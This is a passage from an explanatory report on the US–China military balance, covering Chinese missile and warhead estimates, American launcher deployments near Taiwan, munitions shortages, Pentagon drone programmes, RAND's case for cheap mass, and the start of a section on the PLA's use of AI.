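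To reload a launcher, a crew needs a crane vehicle and trucks carrying spare missiles. Eveleth estimates that three or four heavy vehicles accompany each short- or medium-range launcher, which makes launchers hard to count in satellite images. He counted 216 short-range and 252 medium-range launchers, compared with the Pentagon's 300 of each. He thinks the Pentagon probably included launchers for the DF-16 missile in both classes, in which case adding its two figures would count some launchers twice. He still found the Pentagon's figures believable, because he could have missed some launchers or new brigades.

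Intercontinental launchers are easier to count because they have no reloads. A base with 12 very large garages probably has 12 launchers. Eveleth's count of about 500, including training silos, matched the Pentagon's figure for 2024.

### Intercontinental missiles and nuclear warheads

China has 550 intercontinental launchers but only 400 missiles for them. Between its 2024 and 2025 reports, the Pentagon raised its launcher figure by 50 and left its missile figure unchanged. Much of the growth in launchers comes from silos, which are underground shafts for storing and launching large missiles. China is building 320 silos in three desert fields.

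Construction is still under way at all three silo fields, and factories may still be producing the missiles for these silos, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks nuclear forces. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, points out that it is unclear whether the Pentagon's launcher figure includes unfinished launchers. Using 550 as the size of the force could therefore overstate how many missiles China can fire now.

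The Pentagon believes the PLA has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues checked images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading. The Pentagon may have other evidence, such as intercepted communications or human sources. Some silos may have had faulty lids, a problem the Pentagon attributes to corruption in military procurement. In April and May 2024, camouflage covers appeared over more than 30 silos at one field, probably to hide repairs.

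The same researchers estimated that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in July 2026. The Federation of American Scientists put the American stockpile at 3,700 in 2025, about six times as many. China probably stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, whereas the United States keeps some on missiles ready to launch.

The estimate of 620 warheads relies partly on the Pentagon's figures, which put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. The researchers could reach that total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Commercial satellite images have not shown the PLA loading those silos, which may account for about a quarter of the estimate.

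Adams expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year for four years. The Pentagon's estimate rose by about 100 a year, from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. The forecast is therefore plausible, although the Pentagon also reported that production had slowed. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. To build many more, it would have to produce more of these materials.

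Some earlier forecasts were far too high. In 1984 the DIA projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. The Pentagon's 2022 forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 appears simply to have assumed that the recent growth rate would continue, and its later reports have omitted that forecast.

### The DF-26's two roles

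The DF-26 accounts for all the growth in the DIA's 2025 count. It is a truck-launched missile that can hit ships and land targets, and its range of about 4,000 km is enough to reach the American bases on Guam. The PLA had 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018 and has about 300 now. Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer quoted in *China has a lot more missiles* (Panella, 2024), suggested that China now had enough DF-26s to use them against destroyers, amphibious ships and tankers as well as aircraft carriers.

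The DF-26 can also carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the whole force, fewer than one for every five missiles, so most DF-26s probably have conventional missions. But an American commander watching a launch could not be sure which kind of warhead was coming. The United States could mistake a conventional attack on an airfield on Guam for a nuclear one and retaliate with nuclear weapons. It could also strike first if it saw the PLA preparing to launch.

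The United States would also have a strong reason to attack DF-26 launchers early in a war, to protect its ships and bases. Some of those launchers might carry nuclear warheads, so Beijing could mistakenly conclude that Washington was trying to destroy its nuclear forces, even if neither side wanted a nuclear war.

The size of the risk depends partly on how easily crews can change warheads. Some analysts have described a "fast switch" that crews can make even after loading the missile onto its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because a nuclear mission probably needs special equipment, software and trained personnel. If only certain brigades had nuclear missions, an enemy could try to avoid attacking them, but at least one brigade, at Korla in western China, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

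The Pentagon also thinks the DF-26 would be well suited to carry a nuclear warhead with a yield below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb's. Such a weapon would give China an option for a limited nuclear strike. It would also give American commanders more reason to fear that a single DF-26 aimed at a base was nuclear.

### The INF Treaty and the American launchers

Until 2019 the United States could not deploy similar missiles on land. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred Washington and Moscow from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. China was not a party to the treaty, and its medium-range, intermediate-range and cruise missiles all have ranges the treaty covered. They make up 2,150 of the 3,450 missiles in Adams's count. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking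 it.

The US Army then adapted two missiles that the Navy already used. Its Typhon launcher fires the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range of about 1,600 km, and the SM-6, which can hit aircraft and ships a few hundred kilometres away. A Typhon battery has four launchers, and the Army plans one battery for each of five task forces, according to Centrum.cz's *MRC Typhon* (2026). The Army would then have 20 launchers worldwide, compared with about 600 for China's medium- and intermediate-range missiles. American ships carry the same missiles as Typhon, so a new battery gives the United States another place to fire from but does not add to its munitions stock.

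China's build-up was the main reason for the Army's investment, according to Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026). American commanders worried that Chinese missiles could keep their forces out of the western Pacific. Mobile launchers scattered across islands are harder to find than a large air base, and they can threaten Chinese ships even when American warships are elsewhere.

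Typhon arrived in the Philippines for an exercise in 2024 and has stayed. In October 2026 Major General Bernard Harrington, who commands the Army's forces for this kind of operation in the Pacific, said it had been there for more than 30 consecutive months and that the Philippine armed forces had asked for it, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory*. Gomez (2026) reported in *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm* that the United States had agreed in February 2026 to send more missile launchers. Chavez (2026) reported in *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill* that a Typhon fired a Tomahawk during a drill there in May.

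The U.S. Army temporarily deployed its Typhon missile launchers to an American base at Iwakuni, Japan, in September 2025. In June 2026 it moved Typhon to Kanoya, the system's first deployment to a base of Japan's own armed forces, according to The Insider's *Russia demands removal of of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026). By 23 October Typhon had arrived for storage at Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa, according to UDN's *日防衛省沖繩防衛局透露：美軍「堤豐」中程飛彈系統已運抵嘉手納基地*, which cited Japan's Kyodo news agency. Japanese officials would not say how many launchers were there, but they said that the arrangement was not permanent and that no unit to operate the system would be stationed at the base.

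Storage at Kadena still lets the Army use Typhon sooner, because it would have to fly in soldiers but not the heavy launchers. Shinjiro Koizumi, Japan's defence minister, said storing the launcher there would show that American forces could deploy quickly, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Military to Store Typhon Missile Launcher in Okinawa*. Local governments asked for the plan to be withdrawn because they feared the launcher would stay.

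The Marine Corps has sent NMESIS, a shorter-range launcher that can hit ships about 185 km away, to both countries. Marines took it to the Batanes, the Philippine islands closest to Taiwan, and then based it on Okinawa from June 2026. For an exercise in late October, they planned to place it on the Japanese island of Yonaguni for the first time, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps anti-ship weaponry to see exercise action on remote Japan* (2026). Yonaguni is 110 km from Taiwan, so a launcher there could hit ships anywhere between the two islands.

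The Army has practised similar moves with HIMARS, a truck that fires guided rockets or short-range ballistic missiles. In April 2026 American forces took one to Itbayat, a Philippine island about 160 km from Taiwan, and a few weeks later they landed another on Balabac, at the opposite end of the country. Military Times reported that General Ronald Clark, the Army's commander in the Pacific, said the movements were meant to be visible and to make adversaries hesitate.

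### China's objections

Beijing sees the launchers as a threat to Chinese territory. Irtafax's *Китай заявив про загрозу стабільності через комплекси США Typhon у Японії* reported that on 21 September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called Typhon a strategic offensive weapon and said its deployment in Japan increased the risk of military confrontation and an arms race. China had protested formally to Japan. *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan* (Chavez, 2025) reported that China had also objected to Typhon's first deployment there a year earlier.

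*US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused Washington of using exercises to bring launchers in and then keeping them there. That describes the Philippine deployment well, but it fits Japan less well because the 2025 deployment there was temporary. However, nobody has announced a date for removing the launcher now in Okinawa.

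Whether Typhon is an offensive weapon depends largely on which missile it fires. An SM-6 can defend an island against approaching aircraft and ships, while a Tomahawk fired from Japan can also reach air bases and command posts on the Chinese mainland. The two loads look the same from outside the launcher, so Chinese planners have reason to prepare for Tomahawks. NMESIS should worry them less, since from Yonaguni or the Batanes it can threaten ships near Taiwan but cannot reach the mainland. Jervis thought that being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones could ease a security dilemma. A force made up mainly of short-range anti-ship missiles would make that distinction easier to draw.

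The order of events suggests that the United States was mainly reacting to China. China already had a large force of land-based missiles when the INF Treaty ended, and it had about 250 DF-26 launchers by the time Typhon reached the Philippines. China's reaction to Typhon so far has mostly been diplomatic. It added 50 DF-26 missiles in 2025, but this is weak evidence of a response to the American launchers because the build-up began years earlier.

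Russia has reacted more directly, though the American launchers were meant for a possible war with China. In August 2025 it ended its voluntary moratorium on deploying the missiles the treaty had banned, citing Typhon in the Asia-Pacific as one of its reasons, The Insider reported.

### The salvo model

Counts of missiles and ships do not show what would happen if the missiles attacked the ships. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who later taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, developed a simple model of such attacks. In its basic form:

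ships lost = (missiles fired − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed per ship

The answer cannot be less than zero or more than the number of ships in the fleet. The following examples use invented numbers. In each, 40 missiles attack at once, and two hits disable a ship.

| Defending fleet | Missiles stopped | Hits | Ships lost | Ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ships, each stopping 3 missiles | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
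| 8 ships, each stopping 4 missiles | 32 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 ships, each stopping 5 missiles | 40 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 ships, each stopping 3 missiles | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If each of the eight ships stops one more missile, the fleet loses four ships instead of all eight. A comparison that counts only ships and attacking missiles would not show this difference. Adding two ships has a similar effect, with five lost and five left, but two more destroyers would cost billions of dollars and take years to build.

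Better software could account for that extra interception. A fire control system tracks incoming missiles, predicts their paths and shows a crew when to fire and at what. If two ships shoot at the same missile while another gets through, they have wasted an interceptor. A system that divides targets among the fleet can prevent this. In *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, Paparo (2026) says AI-enabled fire control is critical against fast, manoeuvring missiles because it can coordinate several layers of defence. He does not say how many more missiles it would stop, and the improvement from three to four in the example is an assumption.

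The attacker can respond by firing more missiles. If each of the eight ships stops four, 48 missiles would again disable the whole fleet. Eight extra missiles would therefore cancel the benefit of the better software, and the result would depend on which side could afford the next improvement.

The basic formula also leaves out ammunition. Suppose each of the eight ships has eight interceptors for this attack and fires two at each missile it engages to improve its chances. Together, the ships can stop 32 missiles before they run out. The four ships that survive the first 40 missiles would have no interceptors left, so eight more missiles would be enough to disable them.

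The model simplifies battle in other ways. It spreads hits evenly across the fleet. In a real attack, five missiles might strike one ship and none another, so the fleet could lose fewer ships than the formula predicts. The model also treats all ships and missiles as identical and gives a single result rather than a range of possible outcomes. Its basic form assumes the attacker knows where the ships are. A carrier can move many kilometres while a long-range missile is in flight, so the PLA would need satellites, aircraft or other sensors to track it. Decoys and jamming could also draw missiles away.

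Small changes in the model's inputs can greatly change the result. In the example, the fleet loses every ship if each stops three missiles, but none if each stops five. Real performance probably varies with the weather, the type of missile and the crew's training, and a fault in shared software could weaken every ship at once. The model is therefore more useful for showing which improvements matter than for predicting the result of a battle.

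### What the war with Iran used up

The United States has probably used between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that Defense Daily reported in October 2026. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, so the United States could have used some of the interceptors before the 2026 Iran war. The CBO put the cost of the war at $38 billion up to 1 August.

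If between a third and a half of the interceptors remain, the stock would have to double or triple to return to its earlier level. The estimate covers interceptors as a group, but some types can hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, while others stop aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. The shortage of one type could therefore be worse than the group average.

Stocks of long-range missiles for attacking ships and land targets were already a concern before the war, when a defence analyst told Fox News that the United States would run out of long-range munitions after about a week of fighting over Taiwan. Such estimates depend heavily on the rate of fire set by commanders, who could ration the most useful missiles. But rationing would leave more Chinese ships and launchers intact in the first days of the fighting, when an invasion fleet might be crossing the strait.

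The war also drew munitions away from Asia. General Xavier Brunson, who commands American forces in South Korea, told the Senate in April 2026 that his command was sending munitions to the Middle East, but that they had not yet been moved. He denied a newspaper report that part of a THAAD battery, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles, had left South Korea, according to The Washington Times (2026). If he is right, the launchers stayed, but that is little evidence of how many interceptors remained.

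### How long the shortage could last

Paparo warned Congress in April 2026 that production timelines were "misaligned with operational expenditures", meaning that factories were not replacing weapons as quickly as American forces used them. He asked for more torpedoes, long-range anti-ship missiles, Tomahawks that can hit ships, and SM-3 and SM-6 missiles, among other weapons. Typhon fires two of these missiles, Tomahawk and SM-6.

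When asked at the hearing how soon companies could replace the weapons used in the Middle East, Paparo said they would need one to two years to expand production. "It won't be soon enough," he added, according to The Washington Times. Counting from April 2026, production would reach the higher rate between April 2027 and April 2028, while the PLA aims to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027.

Rebuilding the stock would take longer than expanding production. In a hypothetical example, a force that fired 600 interceptors and received 100 new ones a year would need six years to replace them. If output doubled after two years, the force would have received 200 by then and would get the other 400 over the next two years, for a total of four years. A larger increase would shorten the wait, but any interceptors fired in the meantime or promised to allies would lengthen it.

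The shortage is probably less serious than the headline figures suggest. The CBO's estimate covers interceptors, not the torpedoes and anti-ship missiles that would matter most against an invasion fleet. Paparo himself said that the Pentagon's pressure on manufacturers was producing good progress. Money is also unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the estimated cost of the war up to August was less than 3 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027.

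Cheaper weapons could replace some of the expensive missiles. Paparo wants new suppliers to build low-cost cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and drones. Harrington wants to combine missiles with attack drones and uncrewed boats to give commanders more options when stocks are low. These weapons could sink ships or destroy launchers before they fire. They are much less useful against a ballistic missile already heading for Guam, so they would ease the shortage of strike weapons sooner than the shortage of interceptors.

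Paparo also argued that a victory over Iran would help deter China by showing that the United States was willing to use force. That could partly offset the effect of smaller U.S. stocks, but Chinese planners can also read estimates of how many interceptors the United States has used. China has not had to use its missiles in a comparable war. The analyst who spoke to Fox News said China's arms industry also has problems, including inefficient state-owned companies and poor maintenance. Some of China's missiles may therefore not be ready to fire.

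The evidence for a serious shortage is strongest for interceptors, and that shortage will probably last beyond April 2028 unless production rises very steeply. Until it ends, the United States could put more launchers on the islands near Taiwan but would have fewer interceptors to protect them and the bases that supply them.

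## American drone programmes for a war over Taiwan

The United States cannot build warships as quickly as China, and it will probably be short of interceptors for years. Since 2023 the Pentagon has therefore tried to offset China's numbers with uncrewed systems that are cheap enough to lose. Deliveries have fallen well behind its targets, and most of the drones it has received under these programmes cannot fly far enough to cross the Taiwan Strait.

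### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator in August 2023. Its goal was to give the armed forces autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" by August 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet* (2024). The Pentagon called these systems "attritable", meaning that commanders would accept losing them.

The exact number of drones delivered is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). A Congressional Research Service review found that the Pentagon had fielded only "hundreds" by the deadline, according to the American radio station WTMA (2025). T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator-1 until a few months earlier, still called it a success (Maher, 2025). His team had delivered hundreds of drones and, according to the technology news site MeriTalk, put thousands more on contract.

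Technical problems caused much of the shortfall. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. Some of the designs officials chose were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Officials also had trouble buying software that could command large numbers of different drones. Replicator also lacked a permanent home and consistent funding, as Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) points out.

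Supporters argue that Replicator's main achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. Later events give this some support, since the Pentagon received more than 13,000 small drones within six months of a competition in early 2026. However, the war in Ukraine had also shown how useful such drones were, so the Pentagon might have sped up its purchases even without Replicator.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

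The Washington Times (2025) reported that in late 2025 the Pentagon moved all of Replicator's projects to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within Special Operations Command. DAWG focuses on larger attack drones and small boats, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small drones for ground troops.

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the administration requested nearly $54 billion, which the group could spend over up to five years, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Spread evenly over five years, that would still be almost 50 times its 2026 budget each year.

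Less than a third of the money would buy drones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the request:

| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |
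| Total | $53.6 billion |

Congress may not provide all of it. The anonymous news site PureSource News reports that only $1 billion is in the regular budget and the rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget laws with a simple majority in the Senate. Members of both houses' appropriations committees doubted the plan to fund $350 billion of defence spending this way, according to a summary published alongside Defense Daily's *Navy Reveals Long-Term MUSV Fleet Size*. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked for about $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems. Oliverio treats this sum as separate from the budget request, but if PureSource News is right, much of it is probably already in that request.

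The Pentagon has also kept changing who runs its drone programmes. In mid-2026 Hegseth put DAWG under a new drone office that can buy systems, move money between programmes and stop a system from entering service (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). He then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by 1 October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command with its own staff and career paths could give drones the permanent organisation that Replicator lacked, but until it is established, each reorganisation could delay purchases.

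### Drone Dominance

Drone Dominance is a $1.1 billion programme to buy small one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets and explode. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a soldier steers using live video from the drone's camera. Companies enter competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones, and the companies whose drones perform best receive purchase orders.

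The Pentagon plans to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). That appears to be a reduction, because in December 2025 the Army announced a plan to buy about 340,000 drones over two years for $1 billion, apparently under the same programme.

The Department of War said it had ordered 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet. On 25 August 2026, its tracking website showed orders for only 22,320, of which companies had delivered 13,440 (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The contracts required full delivery within four and a half months, but after more than five months only three of the 11 companies had finished. Some of the delivered drones were still listed as awaiting inspection, so fewer than 13,440 were ready for use.

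The drones are improving. Only 24 per cent of those in the first Gauntlet reached 10 km. In the second, which ended in September, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more. Together with the 30,000 it says it has ordered, that would leave at least 110,000 to buy through the remaining competitions. The last is due around autumn 2027, and companies had five months to deliver after the first, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). If they have five months again, the final drones would arrive in early 2028.

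Hegseth said in October that the Pentagon would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions later. Other programmes add to the Drone Dominance deliveries. The Marine Corps, for example, ordered about 8,000 drones from the company Neros for $17 million, or roughly $2,125 each. Even with these additions, reaching hundreds of thousands within a year would require a very steep increase in production.

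### Hellscape

Paparo described the main plan for using drones around Taiwan in a 2024 interview with the Washington Post. He wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if a Chinese invasion fleet set out. Large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would attack the fleet and delay it for about a month, giving other American forces time to arrive. He said some of the capabilities were classified.

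An invasion fleet would be vulnerable to this kind of attack because it has to keep carrying troops, vehicles and supplies to a small number of landing areas for weeks. Drones could damage landing craft, force transports to change course and make their escorts use up interceptors. Missiles that arrived afterwards would then be more likely to get through, as in the salvo model. In his April 2026 statement, Paparo listed the higher cost of assault operations among the effects of cheap, massed uncrewed systems.

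The plan would work only if the United States had enough drones within reach of the strait before the fleet sailed. There is no public evidence that it does. In a report to Congress, Indo-Pacific Command sought nearly $2.5 billion for uncrewed systems, including surface and underwater vessels, according to Mint. The request suggests that much of the force still has to be bought.

Like the NMESIS anti-ship launchers, short-range drones on Taiwan could not reach the Chinese mainland, so they should worry Beijing less than larger drones and boats, which can travel much further.

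### Drone ships and boats

The US Navy expects to have more than 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, along with thousands of small ones. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the group developing them, gave these figures in Stassis (2026), *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific*. In April 2026 the Navy had about four medium vessels, the prototypes Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Mariner and Ranger.

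These vessels are small by naval standards. Sea Hunter and Seahawk are each about 41 metres long and displace 157 tons, according to Okdiario's *The U.S. Navy wants to spread thousands of robot boats*. They can carry sensors that extend the view of crewed ships and help find submarines. The Navy also wants to add weapons and other equipment to its new vessels.

In September 2026 the Navy announced that it would buy 30 medium vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026). They cost an average of $40 million each, and the first are due before October 2027. With the four prototypes the Navy would have 34, so it could reach its Indo-Pacific goal only by sending almost all of them there. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that the Navy has long struggled to build larger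 fleets of these vessels.

The technology is further along than the size of the fleet suggests. During an exercise that began in 2023, the four prototypes sailed 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under autonomous control, and visited Japan and Australia. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported a drone boat's first deployment in October 2026, presumably its first as a regular part of the fleet. The tests before the September orders included detecting nearby vessels, following the international rules for avoiding collisions and completing a long mission. These skills are necessary, but the tests do not show that a vessel could survive an attack by the PLA.

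The plan for thousands of small boats is at an earlier stage. Ukraine has used explosive boats successfully against Russian ships in the Black Sea, but Rear Admiral Douglas Sasse warned that such tactics would not transfer easily to the Pacific. Boats there have to travel much further and have fewer places to hide or recover.

### What AI adds

AI can help a drone navigate without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. The software can estimate a drone's position from its motion sensors, or compare camera images with a stored map. The map method is much less useful over open water, where there are few landmarks. DroneXL reported that the Pentagon planned to include satellite jamming in the second Gauntlet, but the results Harper described do not include how many drones kept working under it. The prototype ships have sailed autonomously for long distances, but that does not show they could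 do so while the PLA jammed their navigation.

Target recognition is already in use in a limited form. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, a combat-tested version of the Shrike, the Ukrainian-designed drone that won the first Gauntlet, lets an operator select a target up to a kilometre away. A second camera can then guide the drone to the target even if jamming cuts the operator's connection. Finding a landing ship among decoys and civilian vessels without an operator's help would be considerably harder.

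Software could also let a few people control many drones by dividing targets among the drones and timing their attacks from several directions. The armed forces have tested this in limited scenarios, and the Pentagon hopes to soon field groups of drones that one operator can direct. Fully autonomous coordination of large groups remains a technical challenge, especially when jamming disrupts communications, according to Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*. A Hellscape with thousands of drones depends heavily on coordination software, because the United States could not easily provide a trained operator for each one.

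### RAND's case for cheap mass

Researchers at RAND, an American think-tank, argued in January 2026 that AI could favour many cheap systems over a few expensive ones. Their report covers four kinds of military competition, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding, according to MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the argument in more detail.

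The argument about quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War:

fighting strength = lethality of each unit × (number of units)²

The model squares the size of each force because a larger force does more damage and also has more units for the enemy to destroy. In RAND's example, 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as a simpler drone, face 950 of those drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. In the model, about 300 drones survive, which is the square root of the difference between the two strengths.

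A threefold advantage in numbers therefore cancels a ninefold advantage in lethality. RAND takes the ninefold figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. The researchers think this is probably about the largest advantage in quality a country could expect against a sophisticated opponent.

In the past, the side with more aircraft often had to spend more overall. AI could change that because an autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and can be stored for years like a missile. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy 1,410 of the robotic aircraft, more than the 900 it would need to match those J-20s if each were nine times as lethal.

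*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a second RAND paper (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that cheap, adaptable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces, but that the Pentagon would also have to change its training, organisation and culture.

RAND does not expect cheap drones to replace sophisticated platforms altogether. Advanced aircraft and ships can still carry heavy weapons over long distances and transport smaller drones to the fight. The US Air Force likewise wants its cheaper aircraft to complement crewed fighters, according to War on the Rocks.

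### Distance, countermeasures and Chinese parts

The square law applies only if every unit can join the fight at once, which is difficult in the Pacific. RAND's 950 drones might have to arrive in three equal waves, for example, if they lacked enough launch sites or started at different distances. The 300 fighters would then destroy all three waves and still have about 238 aircraft left, even though the number and quality of the drones had not changed.

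The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. A drone with a range of 15 km could hit landing craft approaching a Taiwanese beach, but it could not cross the strait or reach Taiwan from Yonaguni, the nearest Japanese island. Guam is about 2,700 km from Taiwan, roughly three days by boat at 20 knots. Short-range drones would therefore have to be on Taiwan before the war or travel there aboard larger aircraft or ships, which the PLA could attack.

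Larger drones can cover more of the distance. LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, can fly hundreds of kilometres, and American forces first used it in combat against Iran in March 2026, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*. It could reach the strait from islands in Japan or the northern Philippines, but the United States would need those governments' permission to launch it from there.

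Longer range also means a smaller payload, because fuel and batteries take up weight that could go to explosives. A small drone can damage a radar or set fire to a landing craft, but it is unlikely to sink a large warship. An explosive boat can carry much more and hit a ship at the waterline, but it is slower and has to get past the escorts.

Jamming is a serious problem for drones that depend on a radio link. The Shrike that won the first Gauntlet avoids it by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the operator's commands and the video. It scored 99.3 points out of 100, almost 12 more than the runner-up. The cable is at most about 20 km long, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026), so the drone works only at short range.

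The PLA could also use AI to hide its forces. RAND describes software that would coordinate decoys, false radio signals and troop movements to confuse an enemy's sensors. A swarm that attacked decoy ships would waste many of its drones. China can also build cheap drones, so American bases and ships would face swarm attacks too. Paparo wants cheaper defences for this reason, and the Pentagon's request for these defences is almost as large as its request for drones.

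Manufacturing may be the greatest difficulty for the United States. If large numbers of drones favour the side that can manufacture them, RAND's argument could favour China. Ukraine and Russia make millions of FPV drones a year using cheap Chinese parts, but US law forbids the American armed forces from buying drones with such parts. According to Roblin, a shortage of legal motors, batteries, chips and sensors probably caused the late deliveries. Drone Dominance is partly meant to solve this problem by placing large orders, which give companies a reason to build parts factories. The Pentagon says the drones in the second Gauntlet were cheaper and used more American suppliers, but it has not yet shown that those suppliers can support the production of hundreds of thousands of drones.

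### Why a drone total is a poor indicator

War on the Rocks notes that the Pentagon has no standard for what counts as "affordable mass". A total can therefore combine very different systems. One medium drone ship, for example, costs as much as almost 19,000 of the Marine Corps' small drones.

| System | Reach | Likely starting point | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | 15 to 20 km | Taiwan, or a vessel close to it | 13,440 delivered under Drone Dominance by August |
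| LUCAS attack drones | hundreds of km | Taiwan, nearby islands or ships | used in combat |
| Small drone boats | varies widely | nearby harbours or larger ships | thousands planned by 2030 |
| Medium drone ships | thousands of km | bases across the Pacific | about four prototypes, 30 on order |

The total number of drones can be a poor guide to how many would hit a target, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Taiwan's defenders have 100,000 short-range drones, spread evenly over ten stretches of coast, and the PLA lands on one of them. Only 10,000 drones are within range. If 30 per cent of those fail or cannot launch in time, 7,000 remain, and if jamming and gunfire stop 80 per cent of these, 1,400 hit something. If the PLA's defences improve enough to stop 90 per cent, only 700 do, and the defenders would need twice as many drones to do the same damage.

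The replacement rate also matters because armies use up small drones quickly. A force using one million drones a year would need about 2,700 a day, so the 13,440 delivered by August would last about five days. That rate reflects a long land war like the one in Ukraine, and a battle for a few beaches might use fewer. But if the PLA blockaded Taiwan, replacements might not reach the island.

A large stock of drones may also lose value before a war starts. Uncrewed aircraft can sit in storage for years, as RAND says, but drones in Ukraine have needed frequent changes to keep up with new jamming. Hegseth said that war showed the ability to adapt mattered more than any one type of drone. DAWG plans to buy heavily in its first years and then reduce orders while keeping production lines open. That would give the United States some drones at the start of a war and a way to make newer ones, provided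 the factories could get enough parts.

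## Artificial intelligence in China's armed forces

China is building drones too, but the PLA wants to use AI much more widely. It hopes software will sort through data from all its services, find the weak points in an opponent's forces and help commanders attack them before the opponent can react. There is good evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely with such software, but much less evidence that its units could already use it in combat.

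### From mechanised to intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a series of three changes, set out in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). Mechanisation gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft. "Informatisation" connects them through networks and sensors, so that a ship can fire at a target that an aircraft has found. "Intelligentisation" adds AI and other new technologies to analyse the data, speed up decisions and let machines do more of the work. The PLA calls war fought this way "intelligentised warfare".

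The three changes overlap and depend on one another. For example, software cannot analyse a ship's radar data if the ship cannot reliably send it. China's public goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together. According to the Department of War, the PLA was still developing its theory and doctrine for intelligentised warfare in 2024.

### Multi-Domain Precision Warfare

Since 2021, PLA writings have called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare the PLA's "core operational concept", meaning its general idea of how to fight a powerful opponent such as the United States. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, along with the "cognitive domain" of people's beliefs and decisions. The concept is meant to guide the PLA's future equipment, training and more detailed plans.

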